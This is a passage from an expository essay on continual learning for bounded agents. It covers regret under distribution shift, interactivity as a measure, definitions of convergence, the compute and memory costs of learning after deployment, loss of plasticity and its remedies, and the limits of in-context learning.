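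One example is a network that predicts electricity prices in a world with two alternating seasons. A large network learns the rule for each season and then has nothing more to learn. A small one has room for only one rule, so it has to relearn at every change of season, even though the rules themselves stay the same. For a frozen network, each change of season is a distribution shift, and the earlier bound limits its regret only if the seasons are similar.

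Suppose the right rule scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and each season lasts 90 days. A frozen small network averages 0.5. If relearning takes 18 days and predictions score 0 during that time, the learning network averages 0.8. Freezing would be better if relearning took more than 45 days.

Under this objective, forgetting does no harm if the information never becomes useful again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of scoring agents on old tasks regardless of whether those tasks will return. They acknowledge that, by their own measure of long-run average reward, an agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps and then matches a better agent scores as well as the better one. They suspect that this matters little in practice, because slow learning repeatedly lowers the reward of an agent that has to keep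 learning. But for an owner who will use a system for one year, the total reward over that year is the better measure.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar et al., 2024) sets out two conditions for artificial environments used to test agents that keep learning. Extra capacity should keep improving an agent's performance, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) aims to obtain similar conditions by treating the agent as part of its environment. One possible environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that change colour by simple local rules. The agent would be a computer built from those cells. It would occupy a finite part of the grid, so the world would always be bigger than the agent.

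Their agent maximizes *interactivity*, which is how much its past helps to predict its future behaviour:

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

Lewandowski and colleagues score agents by interactivity, a measure of continued learning defined using $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces a behaviour. No general method can compute $K$, so in practice they take the total squared prediction error of a frozen copy of a predictor and subtract the total for the copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's errors add up to 5 and the learner's to 2, interactivity is 3. An agent that stops learning scores zero, and they prove that it is suboptimal by this measure. Because the measure rewards learning itself, the proof doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as forecasting prices, has to keep learning.

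### What it means for a limited agent to have converged

Orton's *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (2023) recommends studying bounded rationality through lifelong learning because there is no final solution to write down, so a theory has to describe the learning process. Without a final solution, it is unclear when an agent has finished learning. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) offers two definitions of convergence. It describes a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state and a policy that chooses actions from it. The state includes everything that can change, such as memory and weights.

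- An agent has converged in *behaviour* when the smallest number of states that could reproduce its future behaviour has stopped falling.
- It has converged in *performance* when its *distortion* has stopped falling. Distortion is the largest difference in expected future performance between two occasions on which the agent is in the same internal state.

An agent that eventually pulls only one lever of a slot machine needs one state. The simplified tracking agent always needs two, one for each colour, so by the first definition it has converged from the beginning, although its predictions never settle. If performance means long-run average reward, its distortion is zero because that average is the same from every point.

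The number of states needed to describe a bounded agent's future behaviour is a whole number that can't rise, so it eventually stops changing. Every bounded agent therefore converges in behaviour, even one that updates its weights forever, and the number it settles at is more informative than the fact that it settles. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can converge in behaviour and in performance at different times. Neither kind of convergence measures the shortfall, since an agent that always pulls the worst lever has converged in both senses.

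### What learning costs the agent

An agent that learns on its own machine has less computation left for running its network. Processing a token and learning from it takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone. A machine that can just run a frozen network of 70 billion parameters could therefore run one of only about 23 billion if the network learned from every token. Under the refit of the Chinchilla formula, this reduction raises the size term, the part of the loss due to the network's limited size, from 0.081 to 0.119. Learning after deployment would have to lower the loss by more than 0.038 for the smaller network to outperform the frozen one.

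Learning from only one token in ten takes much less compute, which leaves room for about 58 billion parameters and raises the loss by only 0.005. But learning less often doesn't reduce the memory needed. Adam, a widely used optimizer, stores two extra numbers for each weight, and the gradient adds a third number. If all four numbers have the same precision and memory is a tighter limit than compute, the learning network can have only a quarter as many weights as one that doesn't learn.

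Developers can avoid these drawbacks by retraining the network on other computers and installing the new weights. Kumar and colleagues describe a simple version for electricity prices, in which a new network starts from scratch each month and trains on the last twelve months of data. Each observation therefore goes through twelve separate training runs, and the network learns nothing from older data. Its weights also don't change between installations.

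### Loss of plasticity

Even with enough time and memory, ordinary training methods often fail when learning has to continue. One problem is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning erases old skills that are still useful. Another is *loss of plasticity*, a decline in the ability to learn.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the second problem by training networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks. In one sequence, each task was to distinguish two kinds of image, and accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. If the tasks were about equally hard, an agent that restarted from fresh weights at each task would have avoided most of this loss. This 12-point drop is therefore a rough lower bound on the shortfall late in the sequence,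 provided the agent can tell when a task begins.

A network can lose plasticity when its units become inactive. A unit that replaces negative results with zero may reach weights at which its result is negative for every input. Its output and the slope of the loss with respect to its incoming weights are then always zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites separate work on inactive units and on two other proposed causes, the curvature of the loss and a collapse of that curvature in most directions.

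Dohare and colleagues found loss of plasticity across many architectures and optimizers. Penalizing large weights reduced it substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Their own method, *continual backpropagation*, gives new starting weights to a small fraction of the least-used units after each example, and appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely. It must track how useful each unit is, but this takes little memory, because a layer with a million weights may have only a thousand units.

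Another remedy is based on linear networks, which don't seem to have the problem. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that this holds even for linear networks with many layers. Such networks can learn only linear functions, so the paper proposes a compromise in which each unit passes on both the sine and the cosine of its weighted sum. Where one of these curves is flat, the other is steep, so the unit never blocks the gradient completely.

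Experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing sequences that a learning predictor could follow but a frozen one couldn't. The performance of deep networks with ordinary nonlinear units collapsed, while deep linear networks sustained theirs and did much better with more layers. Extra layers don't let a linear network compute new functions, so they probably helped by letting it change faster. The predictor was also linear, which may have favoured linear policies.

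None of these results shows how quickly a large language model would lose plasticity if it learned from its users for years. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This is a prediction from a founder with a stake in the company, and the published experiments described here use far smaller networks than the trillion-parameter system Oak Lab is aiming for.

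### Learning within the context window

A language model with frozen weights can still adapt to what it reads. When the interviewer brought up in-context learning and stored memories, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." But bounded optimality depends only on how well an agent performs, not on where it stores what it has learned, so his reply doesn't settle the matter. Abel and colleagues' definition also counts both context and weights as parts of the agent's state. A frozen model that reads the last colour from its context and predicts it again is tracking, and on the 20 places it would beat any fixed prediction.

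The context can hold much less information than the weights, however. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries at most 16 bits, so a window of 256,000 tokens holds at most about 4.1 million bits. A billion 16-bit weights hold 16 billion bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. The values the network computes from the tokens add no information. When the window is full, the agent has to drop or summarize something, and when a conversation ends, it loses everything it hasn't saved elsewhere. Saved notes let the agent keep more, but it has to reread them each time, which takes computation that a lesson stored in the weights would not require.

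The frozen weights also limit what the model can learn from its context. The transformers that memorized their training urns, for example, would treat any new urn as one of the old ones. More context can't correct this, but further training could.

An agent may do better with both a stable memory and a fast-changing one than with either alone. Koop reports a test by David Silver of three versions of a Go program against a weak setting of the program GnuGo. The version with only long-term weights, learned before play, won 5 percent of its games. The version with only short-term weights, learned during each game, won 18 percent, and the version with both won 32 percent. A language model similarly combines fixed weights with a context window that holds new information. However, Silver's program could change its short-term weights directly, while a frozen model can use new information only in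 ways it learned during training.
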